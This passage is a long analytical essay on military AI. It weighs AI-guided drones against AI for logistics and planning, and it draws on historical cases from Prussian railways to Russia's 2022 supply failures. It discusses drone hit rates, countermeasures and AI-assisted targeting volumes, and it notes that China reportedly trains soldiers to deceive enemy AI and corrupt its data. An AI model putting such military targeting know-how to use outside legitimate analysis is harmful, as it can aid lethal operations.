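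The figures come from Bondar's interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, not from a trial. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed that the numbers were right. Drone crews should know roughly how often they hit, but manufacturers have a reason to report a large improvement. Crews may also keep the better drones for clearer shots, which would make the technology look more effective than it is.

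The gain from AI depends heavily on the starting point. The same report puts highly skilled pilots at 30–50% without AI. Kirichenko (2025) uses that range as his baseline and gives about 80% with AI, which is only double the range's midpoint.

| Estimate | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain | Number of 10% gains needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, middle of both ranges | 15% | 75% | 5 times | 17 |
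| CSIS, smallest gain within its ranges | 20% | 70% | 3.5 times | 13 |
| Kirichenko, middle of his range | 40% | 80% | 2 times | 7 |
| Kirichenko, smallest gain within his range | 50% | 80% | 1.6 times | 5 |

Even the smallest estimate exceeds the gain from the three 10% improvements. The guidance is also cheap. Published prices for The Fourth Law's modules range from about $50 to $300. A $300 module that raised the success rate from 15% to 75% would lower the cost of each successful attack for any drone that costs more than $75. If the module only doubled the rate from 40% to 80%, it would lower that cost only for drones that cost more than $300.

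"Success" here means that the drone reaches the target, not necessarily that it destroys it. Operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank but may miss the part where the armour is thin. From a success rate of 75%, even perfect guidance could raise the rate by only a third, to 100%.

Part of the gain from AI guidance makes up for hits lost to jamming. Both sides also counter jamming without AI, by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. The fivefold figure compares AI-guided drones with radio-controlled ones, which are vulnerable to jamming, so the gain over cable-guided drones could be much smaller. If Russia and Ukraine both improve their hit rates, the front may become deadlier without giving either side a clear advantage.

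### Pilots, countermeasures and the network behind the drone

Pilots remain the main constraint. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that all unmanned systems still need at least one human pilot and often a whole crew. The Zaporizhzhia drone, whose details became public two weeks later, was at least a partial exception. For most FPV drones, though, AI has made the last kilometre easier, but a person still flies the rest of the way. AI has also made that person easier to replace, since soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

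Each side also keeps finding ways to stop the other's drones. Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones at scale, and after losing access to Starlink satellites in 2026 it turned to drones that relay signals to one another. Troops on both sides use inflatable decoys and wear cloaks that hide their body heat, which can fool recognition models as well as human observers. Ukraine has put terminal guidance into interceptors that chase Russia's jet-powered drones, so the technology that helps drones reach their targets can also help stop them. For this reason, Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, doubts that aerial drones will stay decisive for long. Petraeus's claim that nothing can stop a swarm is also uncertain, because swarms hardly exist yet and defences are still changing.

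Some of those closest to the technology think the individual drone matters less than the network around it. "It's not about a drone having AI in it," Marina Miron of King's College London told Al Jazeera. She said what matters is that a drone passes what it sees to software, which places it on a live map and alerts the nearest artillery unit. A senior Ukrainian defence AI official likewise expects the big change to come from unified networks that speed up decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). Much of what these networks do is intelligence processing, which counts as support work, so those who emphasise drones and those who emphasise support work can both cite the same Ukrainian successes.

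Long-range attacks depend on staff work too. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful strikes on Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of its route autonomously. One of its operators told CSIS that for each mission he receives a 15- to 20-page plan setting out the attack minute by minute. Routes for such drones usually have more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences.

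A speaker in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, a recording from the British defence institute RUSI, gave drones part of the credit for Ukraine's recent improvement but thought "much more of it" came from combining drones, infantry and artillery better. His view is evidence against the claim that robots have already won a war by themselves.

### The Middle East, the United States and China

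Iran's attacks in early 2026 support the argument about numbers better than the argument about autonomy. A drone flying a preset route to a fixed target, such as a runway or refinery, needs no pilot in flight and little or no AI, so numbers alone can threaten such targets. Onboard AI makes a larger difference against moving targets.

RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* notes that Britain's plan promises "AI-enabled swarms". CEPA's *Drone Swarms Herald an Age of Excitement and Angst* lists the United States, France, Iran and Russia among the other countries pursuing them. American firms belonging to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, make AI-equipped interceptors and attack drones that have already flown thousands of missions in Ukraine. This gives the firms combat experience, but it doesn't give American units the drones or practice in using them.

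China is well placed if large numbers of cheap drones turn out to matter most. Steckler writes that the United States could not mass-produce autonomous drones without replacements for Chinese components, and that those replacements don't yet exist. The American lead in training AI engineers, on which Ding's argument relies, would count for less in a contest to build millions of cheap machines. Chinese control of the parts has limits, since Ukraine kept raising its drone output after China banned the sale of key components to it. China is also reportedly training soldiers to deceive enemy AI and attack the data it relies on.

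Steckler adds that American forces would need new doctrine, units, training and supply chains to use such drones fully, and that a major war might not leave them time to make those changes.

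## The case that organisations limit what AI can do

People who hold the third position doubt an assumption behind the arguments for both support work and weapons, that armed forces can make good use of AI once they have it. They think the results, in a depot or a drone unit, depend on whether the organisation keeps usable records, knows what it wants from the software, and will change its training, units and rules. Two states with identical software could then get very different results.

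### Data, prediction and judgment

Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist and former US Navy intelligence officer, have developed this view furthest. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they divide a decision into four parts. Data are the facts that come in. Prediction uses those facts to fill in missing information, such as whether a machine will break down or whether a photograph shows a tank. Judgment sets how much each possible outcome is worth. Action carries out the choice. Machine learning has made prediction easier, but it hasn't settled which outcomes people should value.

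A hypothetical repair shows the difference. Software predicts a 15% chance that a fuel pump will fail in the next month. Replacing the pump early makes sense if

chance of failure > cost of replacing it early ÷ cost of a failure

The same predicted chance of failure can justify different decisions about the pump. If early replacement costs $2,000 and a failure costs $10,000, the threshold for replacement is a 20% chance of failure, and the mechanics should leave the pump alone. In wartime a failure might also lose a mission. If the commander puts the total cost of a failure at $40,000, the threshold drops to 5% and they should replace the pump. But if the replacement is the last spare in the theatre, and the commander puts the cost of using it now at $20,000, the threshold rises to 50% and they should wait.

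Goldfarb and Lindsay start from the economic rule that when one good gets cheaper, the goods people use with it become more valuable. Cheaper bread, for example, raises demand for butter. By the same logic, making prediction easier should raise the demand for good data and clear judgment. If people can write down in advance what to do in each case, a machine can apply one judgment to thousands of cases. Otherwise, somebody has to judge each case, and every extra prediction adds to that person's work.

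### Where four tasks fall

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how much data they come with and how hard the judgment is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Automation advantage (logistics and administration) | Automation risk (targeting error) |
| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teaming (intelligence and planning) | Human advantage (strategy and command) |

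A soldier's question about a missing allowance belongs in the top left. The pay records are complete, regulations determine the answer, and a clerk can correct a mistake later. This fits civilian evidence from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's study of call-centre agents. The IMF's *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025) explains that AI matched the skilled agents at predicting the best reply, while judgment about how serious a mistake would be mattered less because the stakes were low.

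A forecast of demand for spare parts belongs in the same cell in peacetime, when aircraft fly predictable hours and mechanics record each repair. A campaign plan belongs in the bottom-left cell because the staff has plenty of maps and intelligence reports, but someone must decide how many ship losses an island would justify.

A decision to strike a building is harder to classify because it involves two questions. One is whether the building still matches its entry on the target list. If the commander has already ruled that barracks may be hit, the judgment is defined, but a machine will attack any building listed as a barracks in an out-of-date record. According to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), an American target list reportedly included the girls' school in Minab, Iran, that a strike hit in February 2026, although by March nobody had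 confirmed that AI played a role. The other question is how much risk to civilians the target justifies, which is a difficult judgment however good the data are.

The scheme favours routine support work as long as the data stay reliable. An enemy can push tasks from the left column to the right by cutting networks, falsifying stock records or fighting in ways the data don't cover. The parts forecast then moves from "automation advantage" to "automation risk". This may be the most dangerous move, because the software keeps ordering the wrong parts with high confidence. The campaign plan moves to "human advantage", which is less dangerous because nobody expects a machine to do that work alone. Payroll probably doesn't move, since its records can be kept far from the front.

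The table separates narrow tasks from open-ended ones better than it separates support from combat, so it does not rank support above weapons. Terminal guidance on a drone, for example, belongs in the top left with payroll, because the pilot has already chosen the target and the camera keeps supplying new images of it.

### AI as a product of peace

Lindsay (2023) extends the argument about data in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. He argues that commercial AI works because stable institutions surround it. Companies share technical standards, collect data in the same form for years, and operate under laws that make other people's behaviour fairly predictable. A ride-hailing firm can automate routes and billing because it has standardised maps and records of earlier trips. War removes much of this stability because no higher authority enforces the rules, the other side lies, and the outbreak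 of war is a sign that at least one government misread the situation.

Lindsay tests the point against eight conditions for successful machine learning that Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed in 2017. The task should, for example, have well-defined inputs and outputs, many past examples, clear feedback, and no need for long reasoning that draws on common sense. The patterns the system learns should also not change quickly. War meets almost none of these conditions. Lindsay notes that people expect AI to speed up war, yet faster change would make AI less reliable.

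Lindsay argues that AI has better prospects the more bureaucratic the task, so he expects its most promising military uses to be in logistics, administration, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. He told NPR that back-office decision support was "where the real action is", according to Georgia Tech's *Jon Lindsay on NPR's Short Wave Podcast* (2026). He therefore agrees with much of the support-first position about where armed forces will use AI, but he is much less sure that the gains will improve performance in combat.

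Good supply software can't make up for a bad plan. In *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, published in The National Interest, Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that just-in-time resupply could not have compensated for Russia's failure to expect determined resistance when it invaded Ukraine. They add that the AI helping Ukraine at the time, such as Western analysis of satellite images and the commercial networks moving aid, worked because it relied on peaceful institutions outside the battlefield.

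That last observation also weakens the claim that war removes the conditions AI needs, because war removes them unevenly. A depot in the American Midwest would keep its power, staff and records through most of a war in the Pacific, while a supply point on a Pacific island might lose all three on the first day. Lindsay himself accepts that no war is completely without order. How much of a support system stays outside the enemy's reach is therefore an empirical question, and the answer will differ between countries. Taiwan, for example, has no territory as far from the likely fighting as the Midwest is.

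### Why automation can need more people

Lindsay also argues that, in peacetime as much as in war, each AI system needs people to repair it, get permission to use other offices' data, and adjust it when the mission changes. Secrecy rules slow all of this. As systems come to depend on one another, a change in one can break several others. Lindsay concludes that AI will make armed forces "more reliant on people, not less", even in mundane tasks.

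He takes his best illustration from the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. Parnas wrote in 1985 that military software became reliable only after people had fixed it in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and soldiers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. Missile defence software would leave no time for such repairs, because he expected the war to last 30 to 90 minutes.

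Support software has an advantage here because a war of months gives programmers time to fix a supply system, if the armed forces have enough programmers and can reach the system. But needing those programmers reduces the number of people AI frees. If every ten posts that AI cut required three new ones for data and software, a 10% cut in the support and overhead behind an armoured brigade would free about 860 people, not 1,230. Lindsay gives no such ratio, and without one it is impossible to tell whether the added complexity reduces the benefit or cancels it.

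### Steckler's eight barriers

Goldfarb and Lindsay explain which tasks suit AI. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, asks why a military might fail to adopt it even where it works. He builds on Michael Horowitz's idea of adoption capacity, a military's financial and organisational ability to take up a new technology at scale. He opens with the US Army's twelve-year effort, from 2013 to 2025, to settle on a new fitness test.

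The eight barriers overlap, and Steckler says some restrict software less than drones. The last column is based on his comparisons of the two where he makes them, and on his examples elsewhere.

| Barrier | Example from drones | Effect on support software |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry the computers that the best models need | Weaker, though errors and poor data remain |
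| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as assistants to helicopters | Similar |
| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator programme promised thousands of drones and delivered hundreds by its deadline | Similar |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone | Similar |
| Industrial challenges | American factories lack cheap labour and non-Chinese parts | Much weaker, though software needs data centres and power |
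| Testing and evaluation | An uncrewed Navy helicopter first flew in 2013 but was not cleared for operations until 2019 | Weaker, though realistic tests are hard to design |
| Integration | Units must share out airspace and radio frequencies and train crews | Similar |
| Oversight | Commanders must approve the use of force | Much weaker for non-lethal tasks |

Four of the eight barriers are lower for support software than for autonomous drones, which helps explain why support software can spread faster. A new version costs almost nothing to copy, and a clerk doesn't need a commander's clearance to look up a part. The count is limited evidence, though, because Steckler doesn't measure the barriers, and one severe barrier can matter more than seven mild ones.

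Culture is the barrier Steckler knows best. In Iraq in 2006, pairing drones with Apache helicopters raised mission success from 80% to as much as 95%, according to the brigade commander. The Army later assigned ageing Shadow drones to Apache units, but the drones took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that the helicopters could handle. Some units deployed without them. The Army still kept the arrangement until 2025, and named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion partly for persisting with it. This problem is not specific to drones, and a maintenance office could just as easily report success with software that its mechanics ignore.

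Integration problems can keep software out of use too. During the Navy's 2024 fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based update because he was unsure about relying on it in combat, a defence official told Steckler. Political opposition can also affect AI tools that are not weapons. Google's employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a tool for processing drone footage, and the company let the contract lapse.

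Poor data may be the most serious obstacle for support work. The manager of an Army project to supply AI to other programmes said in 2024 that the service's data were in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. A Navy technology officer said the fleet captured only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produce. A ship that discards its sensor readings lacks the plentiful data that Goldfarb and Lindsay attribute to logistics, even when no enemy interferes.

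The Pentagon has been removing some of these obstacles, including many of its own rules on AI over about eighteen months, according to War on the Rocks. The same publication warns that adoption will still stay within a few early offices unless the department builds up its workforce and infrastructure. Reorganisation can also add delay. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that moving the department's AI office under its research arm would create new bureaucratic barriers. Pentagon officials deny that it would.

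A major war would lower many of the barriers. Ukraine used to take one to two years to approve an uncrewed system and can now do it in two weeks. Steckler expects political and bureaucratic resistance to fall first and cultural resistance next, while parts shortages and integration problems persist. Parts shortages matter much less for software, which suggests that support software could spread faster than autonomous drones once a war had begun. However, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the data this software relies on to be at their worst during a war.

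### What newer models change

When Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020, armed forces that wanted to use AI usually had to train a separate model for each task on many examples of it. Frontier language models usually don't need this. They can read a mechanic's misspelt notes, combine them with a manual, and attempt a job that nobody trained them for. Two of Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's conditions therefore matter much less, namely that a task has many past examples and that it doesn't require common-sense reasoning. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) opposes using language-model agents in lethal decisions, but accepts that militaries want them for their initiative and ability to interpret, qualities that the older theory reserved for people.

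Adoption has also moved faster than the theory implied. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, contrasts AI with technologies such as laser-guided bombs, which spent years in trials and niche roles after they were technically viable. In 2023 Lindsay advised readers to prepare for disappointment, but within three years American forces were using Claude in a major air campaign. An official whom Steckler cites said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the Maven system could process each day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

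Lindsay answered in The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* that only decades of investment and experience made this possible, and that digital systems are "only as good as the organizations that use them". He may be right, but the argument is hard to test if we judge an organisation's quality by whether it succeeded. A fairer test would be to measure the records and training of many similar units, give them all the same model, and see whether the units with better records and training gained more.

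Better models can do more of the work of adopting AI, such as tidying records, but people in the organisation still have to decide which office may see the data.

The argument about data still holds, but more narrowly. A capable model can infer a good deal from incomplete records and may notice that a stock report looks wrong, but it can't recover a fact that nobody recorded and nothing else reveals. A careful enemy will also falsify several sources so that they agree. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2026) lists corrupted data, barriers between classified systems and deception by enemy AI among the reasons that strategic surprise will continue.

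People are also still needed for judgment, but mainly because someone must have the authority to make a choice and answer for it. A current model can set out the case for risking a tanker to supply an island, and may do it better than a tired staff officer. As Goldfarb and Lindsay expected, people have more of these choices to make when prediction becomes easier. If each target takes ten minutes to check, 100 targets a day need about two people on eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 need 104. A headquarters that doesn't find the extra 102 people must check less carefully, leave some targets unused or let the software decide.

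Commanders may also get less practice at making judgements as software takes over more of the work. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop intuition by using it, and that deferring to machines erodes it. They base this on Clausewitz's theory of command, not on measurements of officers. If they are right, the armed forces that automate most in peacetime may be the least prepared to take over from the software when the data fail.

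## What past changes in military support did to the balance

Armed forces reorganised their supply, planning and analysis many times before AI, and a few of those changes came just before or during a war that tested them. Naval and industrial electrification took decades to produce benefits. Some other improvements in support worked within months, and at least one expensive attempt never worked.

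### Prussia's railways and general staff

A nineteenth-century European army kept most of its soldiers at home as reservists. When war came, it had to call them up, equip them and carry them to the frontier, and the side that finished first could attack an enemy who was still arriving. Railways could make this much faster, but only with planning. Prussia's mobilisation against Austria in 1850 was disorganised, and Prussia gave way in the dispute.

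In 1857 Helmuth von Moltke took charge of the Prussian general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned wars in peacetime. He had them work out railway movements in advance. In the spring of 1866 he calculated that Prussia could assemble 285,000 men in 25 days over five railway lines, or about 11,400 a day. Austria, with one line, would need 45 days to assemble 200,000, or about 4,400 a day. The Prussians actually moved 197,000 men in 21 days, about 9,400 a day. Austria had started mobilising earlier, so the railways mainly let Prussia make up for a late start. Prussia won the decisive battle at Königgrätz on 3 July, and the war was over within weeks.

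Weapons explain part of that victory. Prussian infantry had a breech-loading rifle that they could reload lying down and fire several times as fast as the Austrian muzzle-loader. Railways got the Prussian army to Königgrätz, but they can't explain why Austria lost more than 40,000 men there, including prisoners, and Prussia only about 9,000.

The war with France in 1870 separates the two explanations better, because this time the French had the better rifle. They also had the better railways "on practically every account", according to the military historian Martin van Creveld, quoted in Weapons and Warfare. But French administration was poor. The army sent regiments to the frontier before their reservists had joined them, and some men from northern France had to report to a depot in Algeria before joining their units in Alsace. Prussia and its German allies moved about 460,000 men to the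 frontier in 18 days, while France had little more than half as many there. Germany's rail network was no better than France's, so its advantage in mobilisation came from organisation. Germany also had better artillery and a much larger trained reserve, so mobilisation does not explain the whole victory.

The railways helped much less once the troops had got off the trains, because supply broke down beyond the railheads, the last stations an army could use, as van Creveld showed in *When demigods rode rails* (2023). In late June 1866, nearly 18,000 tons of supplies sat on the lines behind the Prussian army because it had no good system for unloading them and carting them forward. In 1870 Moltke had expected to fight on or near the border, using Prussia's own railways, but his armies were soon marching on Paris. They outran their railheads and lived on foraging and local purchases, according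 to an account quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *War and distance*.

The supply breakdown did not stop Moltke's troops because they mostly needed food and fodder, which they could find in the French countryside. Ammunition was less than 1% of their supplies. By 1914, an invading army could still take much of its food from the land, but Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"* points out that it could not forage for shells, fuel or spare parts. A similar breakdown would therefore have halted it.

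France copied the Prussian system after its defeat, introducing general conscription in 1872 and a general staff in 1874. *The Rise of Rail-Power in War and Conquest* (Pratt, 1915) describes the military railway organisation it built. By 1914 France could assemble its armies about as fast as Germany. The German staff carried out another excellent railway deployment that August, but its armies again marched beyond their railheads, and the French used their own railways to bring troops back towards Paris and stop the Germans at the Marne. Prussia's lead in organisation lasted a few decades at most, but it fought both its wars while the lead was large, and the German empire they created lasted until 1918.

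### The convoy calculation

During the Second World War, Britain never had enough escorts, the warships that surrounded merchant convoys in the Atlantic to keep out German submarines (U-boats). The Admiralty thought the best convoy size was about 40 merchant ships and disliked very large convoys because they seemed to put too many ships at risk at once.

The physicist Patrick Blackett ran the Royal Navy's operational research, the use of scientists and data to improve how forces fight. His best-known report, according to Military History Now's *Slide Rule Strategy* (2023), argued for larger convoys. He saw in the statistics that they lost a smaller share of their ships, before anyone could explain why. In 1941 and 1942, convoys of fewer than 40 ships, averaging 32, lost 2.5% of their ships, while larger convoys, averaging 54, lost 1.1%. According to the Naval Submarine League, Blackett tested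 the idea by asking himself how he would send his own children across the Atlantic, and another analyst later worked out the geometry behind it.

Merchant ships fill the area of a convoy, but escorts guard its edge. Area grows in proportion to the number of ships, and the edge grows only with its square root. Escorts also sail some distance outside the convoy, which makes the difference in their task smaller still. Suppose the convoy is a circle, each merchant ship takes up 0.2 square miles, and the escorts sail three miles out:

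length of the escort line = 2π × (√(0.2 × number of ships ÷ π) + 3)

The line is 28.9 miles long for 40 ships and 33.0 miles long for 80, so doubling the convoy lengthens it by only a seventh. If six escorts are enough for 40 ships, seven are enough for 80.

Blackett's group needed three further findings to conclude that larger convoys would have a lower loss rate. U-boats were about as likely to find a small convoy as a large one. A U-boat's chance of getting through the screen depended on the number of escorts per mile of screen. A U-boat that did get through sank about the same number of ships whatever the size of the convoy, because even a small convoy held more targets than the U-boat had time or torpedoes to attack. Each convoy therefore loses roughly the same number of ships, so grouping the same ships into fewer, larger convoys reduces total losses.

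| 240 merchant ships sailing as | Escorts | Miles of screen per escort | Ships lost, at 0.8 per convoy | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six convoys of 40 | 36 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2% |
| Three convoys of 80, same density of escorts | 21 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 1% |
| Three convoys of 80, same number of escorts | 36 | 2.8 | Fewer than 2.4 | Below 1% |

The figure of 0.8 comes from the smaller convoys of 1941–42, since 2.5% of 32 ships is 0.8. If larger convoys had lost the same number each, their rate would have been 1.5%. The actual rate was lower still, at 1.1%, perhaps because they had stronger escorts or sailed at better times. Statistics from the war can't separate these two explanations. The Strategist's *Graph of the week* gives a correlation of only 13% between convoy size and sinkings in the Atlantic in those years. This fits the theory that the number of ships sunk does not depend on the size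 of the convoy, which predicts little or no correlation.

The assumption that U-boats would find large and small convoys about equally often also has limits. American naval analysts estimated that a submarine would sight a lone ship at about 6 miles and a convoy of 64 ships at about 23, mostly because some ship in a large convoy is always making smoke. The sighting range stops growing once a convoy is fairly large, so the assumption works when comparing convoys of 40 and 80 ships but not convoys of 4 and 8.

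The navy began sailing larger convoys in the spring of 1943. Convoys eventually grew to more than 60 merchant ships, with escorts making up less than 12% of the total, according to *Safety in Numbers*. In 1917 the British had begun with one escort for each merchant ship.

In May 1943 Germany lost about 40 U-boats and withdrew most of the rest from the North Atlantic. Larger convoys were only part of the reason. In the same months the Allies got more long-range aircraft, small aircraft carriers, better radar and a supply of decoded German messages, and American shipyards were launching ships faster than U-boats could sink them. In his report, Blackett also argued for more air cover. His analysis did not replace aircraft, but it showed where they would be most useful. He estimated that one long-range Liberator bomber flying from Iceland would save at least half a dozen merchant ships over its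 service life, whereas the same aircraft sent against Berlin would drop less than 100 tons of bombs.

American analysts, including a group under the physicists Philip Morse and William Shockley, did similar work. Others studied bombing. In 1942, crews of the US Eighth Air Force in England put fewer than 15% of their bombs within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Two years later the figure was about 60%, after analysts had recommended that crews fly in tighter formations and release their bombs on the leader's signal. Crews had also become more experienced and German fighters weaker, so the fourfold gain was not all due to the analysts.

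Germany never built an equivalent research organisation during the war and responded with new weapons, such as torpedoes that homed in on the sound of a ship's propellers. After the war, the navies that had learned the lesson risked forgetting it. In *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, Waters (2023) worried that planners would again put abstract assumptions ahead of what the convoy data had shown.

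### Containers in Vietnam

The United States had 23,000 troops in South Vietnam at the end of 1964 and 184,000 a year later. The ports were the bottleneck. Saigon had the country's only large deep-water port, dockers unloaded ships piece by piece, and dozens of vessels waited offshore for weeks. Units reordered supplies that had not arrived, which made the queue longer.

Malcom McLean, whose company Sea-Land had pioneered container shipping in the United States in 1956, persuaded the Pentagon to let him run a container service to Vietnam. His first ship reached Da Nang in August 1967 with 226 containers, which workers unloaded in 15 hours. A larger ship carried about 600 containers to Cam Ranh Bay, about as much cargo as ten conventional ships could carry. A Pentagon review board later estimated that using containers from the start of the build-up would have saved $882 million between 1965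 and 1968.

By the time the containers arrived, though, the worst of the congestion had passed. Army engineers and contractors had built new piers at Cam Ranh Bay, Da Nang and Saigon, some of them prefabricated and towed across the Pacific. Containers probably did more to make a large war cheaper and easier to keep going than to make it possible.

Shipping containers did not change who won the Vietnam War. Communist forces in the South lived mostly off the country and needed less than 100 tons a day from outside, which a few dozen trucks could carry. Containers helped the United States supply half a million soldiers better, but this gave it no comparable advantage over an enemy who needed so little. The United States also could not have kept the technology to itself, because commercial shipping lines spread containers around the world within about a decade.

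The use of shipping containers also spread faster than good records of their contents. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, the United States shipped about 40,000 containers to the Middle East, and soldiers had to open more than half of them to find out what was inside.

### DART and the claim that it paid for AI

That war also produced the most famous success story about AI in logistics. In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush decided to send VII Corps, a heavy armoured force based in Germany, to Saudi Arabia. The corps had no contingency plan for such a move, according to *The VII Corps Deployment to Saudi Arabia*, a thesis at the US Army's staff college. Planners had to decide which units, vehicles and stores would travel on which ships and aircraft, and in what order. A delay at one port could disrupt thousands of later entries in the schedule.

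The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) let planners edit such a plan on a screen, check whether the available transport could carry it out, and try again. It came from a research programme of the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, then sometimes called ARPA) and the Air Force. Engineers gave planners a working version within weeks.

People still repeat the claim that DART repaid DARPA's whole investment in AI. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook attributes the claim to DARPA itself. An early version appears in the Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* of August 1994, which says that DART "reportedly more than offset" all the money DARPA had put into AI research in 30 years. The sentence gives no source or figure for the savings. The claim then changed as others repeated it.

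| Source | What DART is supposed to have repaid |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department, 1994 | ARPA's spending on AI research over 30 years |
| Tate, 1996 | All US government spending on AI research over 30 years |
| Roland and Shiman, 2002 | AI spending in one DARPA programme, from 1983 to 1993 |

*Smart Planning* (Tate 1996) cites the Commerce report but widens its claim from one agency to the whole government. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), a history that DARPA originally commissioned, is more careful, stating only that DART "is said to have" contributed enough to the war to justify the spending.

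According to the Commerce report, the Defense Department spent about $125 million a year on AI research between 1989 and 1994, or $625 million over five years. Thirty years of ARPA's spending probably came to at least several hundred million dollars, and DART would have had to save more than that in a few months. Savings that large are possible in a war that cost about $61 billion, if faster planning meant fewer half-empty ships or idle aircraft. But proving them would require showing what the move would have cost without DART, which none of these accounts does.

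The Commerce Department also had a reason to like the story, since it had drawn on a survey of AI companies and universities and recommended that the government keep funding their research. Victor Reis, who led DARPA during the war, praised other contributions when DARPA (2007) interviewed him. He was especially proud of the infrared beacons his staff designed, built and delivered in ten days, which stopped American aircraft from attacking American vehicles. Another DARPA project, an electronic parts catalogue, had helped his staff find enough transistors.

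DART was probably useful, but its effect on the balance must have been small because the coalition had months to assemble, Saudi Arabia had excellent ports, and Iraq made little attempt to attack them. Slower planning might have delayed the ground war, but it would hardly have reversed the result. The same is true of AALPS, a programme for loading aircraft that, according to the Commerce report, cut the time needed to plan a load from about a week to an hour. Faster planning sped up deployment only if the aircraft would otherwise have had to wait for the plan. The effect of today's planning software is hard to measure for the same reason.

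### A supply system that never arrived

The US Air Force had hundreds of separate computer systems for tracking parts and supplies, many of them decades old. In 2004 it began work on a single replacement, the Expeditionary Combat Support System (ECSS), based on commercial business software. It cancelled the project in 2012 after spending about $1 billion. Finishing would have cost another $1 billion, and the system would not have been ready until 2020, according to the John Locke Foundation.

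Large companies already used software similar to the Air Force's. But such software is designed for organisations that work in a standard way, and the Air Force had neither decided how it wanted to work nor persuaded its own offices to change. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Air Force's Expeditionary Combat Support System (ECSS)* (2014) calls the project a "cautionary tale" about the need to redesign working methods. Senator John McCain, the subcommittee's senior Republican, blamed weak leadership, cultural resistance to change and the lack of a clear idea of what the system was for.

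The Air Force spent eight years and $1 billion on ECSS. Senators told Congress that it had produced no "usable capability", according to the Congressional Record (2014). The Air Force's own reviewers, however, thought much of the work could be reused and that ECSS "wasn't the failure people think it was", according to Federal Times' *Report Details Costly, Failed Air Force Logistics Project* (2013). They also called it the first step towards understanding how large the task was.

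The failure did not visibly weaken the Air Force against any rival, since its staff kept using the old systems. The Air Force did miss whatever improvement in readiness a working system would have brought, which nobody can measure.

### Russia in 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows what can happen when support fails. In late February 2022 Russian columns drove towards Kyiv from Belarus and Russia. Within days, vehicles had run out of fuel, soldiers were looting shops for food, and a convoy up to 40 miles long had stalled north-west of the capital. By early April the Russians had withdrawn from all of northern Ukraine.

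The Russian army moves most of its supplies by rail and has relatively few trucks. It failed to take Chernihiv and Sumy, two railway junctions on the way to Kyiv from the north-east, so trucks had to cover the gap. Alex Vershinin, a retired American officer, had worked out the consequences in November 2021. Suppose a truck takes an hour to load and an hour to unload, averages 45 miles an hour, and works 12 hours a day. A hypothetical fleet of 100 trucks carrying 10 tons each could then deliver:

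| Distance from the railhead | Average speed | Trips per truck per day | Tons delivered per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 miles | 45 mph | 3 | 3,000 |
| 90 miles | 45 mph | 2 | 2,000 |
| 180 miles | 45 mph | 1.2 | 1,200 |
| 90 miles, on a jammed road | 15 mph | 0.9 | 860 |

Vershinin judged that the Russian army could not supply itself much beyond 90 miles from its depots. Traffic jams do even more harm than distance, and ambushes made them worse by destroying trucks and blocking roads. Moltke's armies had run into the same limit with horses and wagons, but they could forage, while tanks need their diesel delivered.

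The attack on Kyiv failed for other reasons besides weak supply. Russian leaders had expected Ukraine to collapse within days, and they told many of their own units about the invasion only at the last moment. Planning for a short war caused some of the supply failure, because the army had little reason to prepare for a long one. Ukrainian artillery and infantry also stopped the columns in hard fighting at the edge of the city.

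Russia recovered quickly, mainly by fighting somewhere easier to supply rather than by using better trucks or software. In mid-April it opened a new offensive in the Donbas, close to its own territory and railways, where it could fire many thousands of shells a day. It captured Lysychansk in early July. Ukraine then used newly supplied American HIMARS rocket launchers, which could hit targets about 50 miles away, to destroy dozens of ammunition depots. Russia responded by spreading out its depots and moving them back, which protected the ammunition but put it further from the guns. Damage to the bridges over the Dnipro helped force Russia to abandon the city of Kherson in November.

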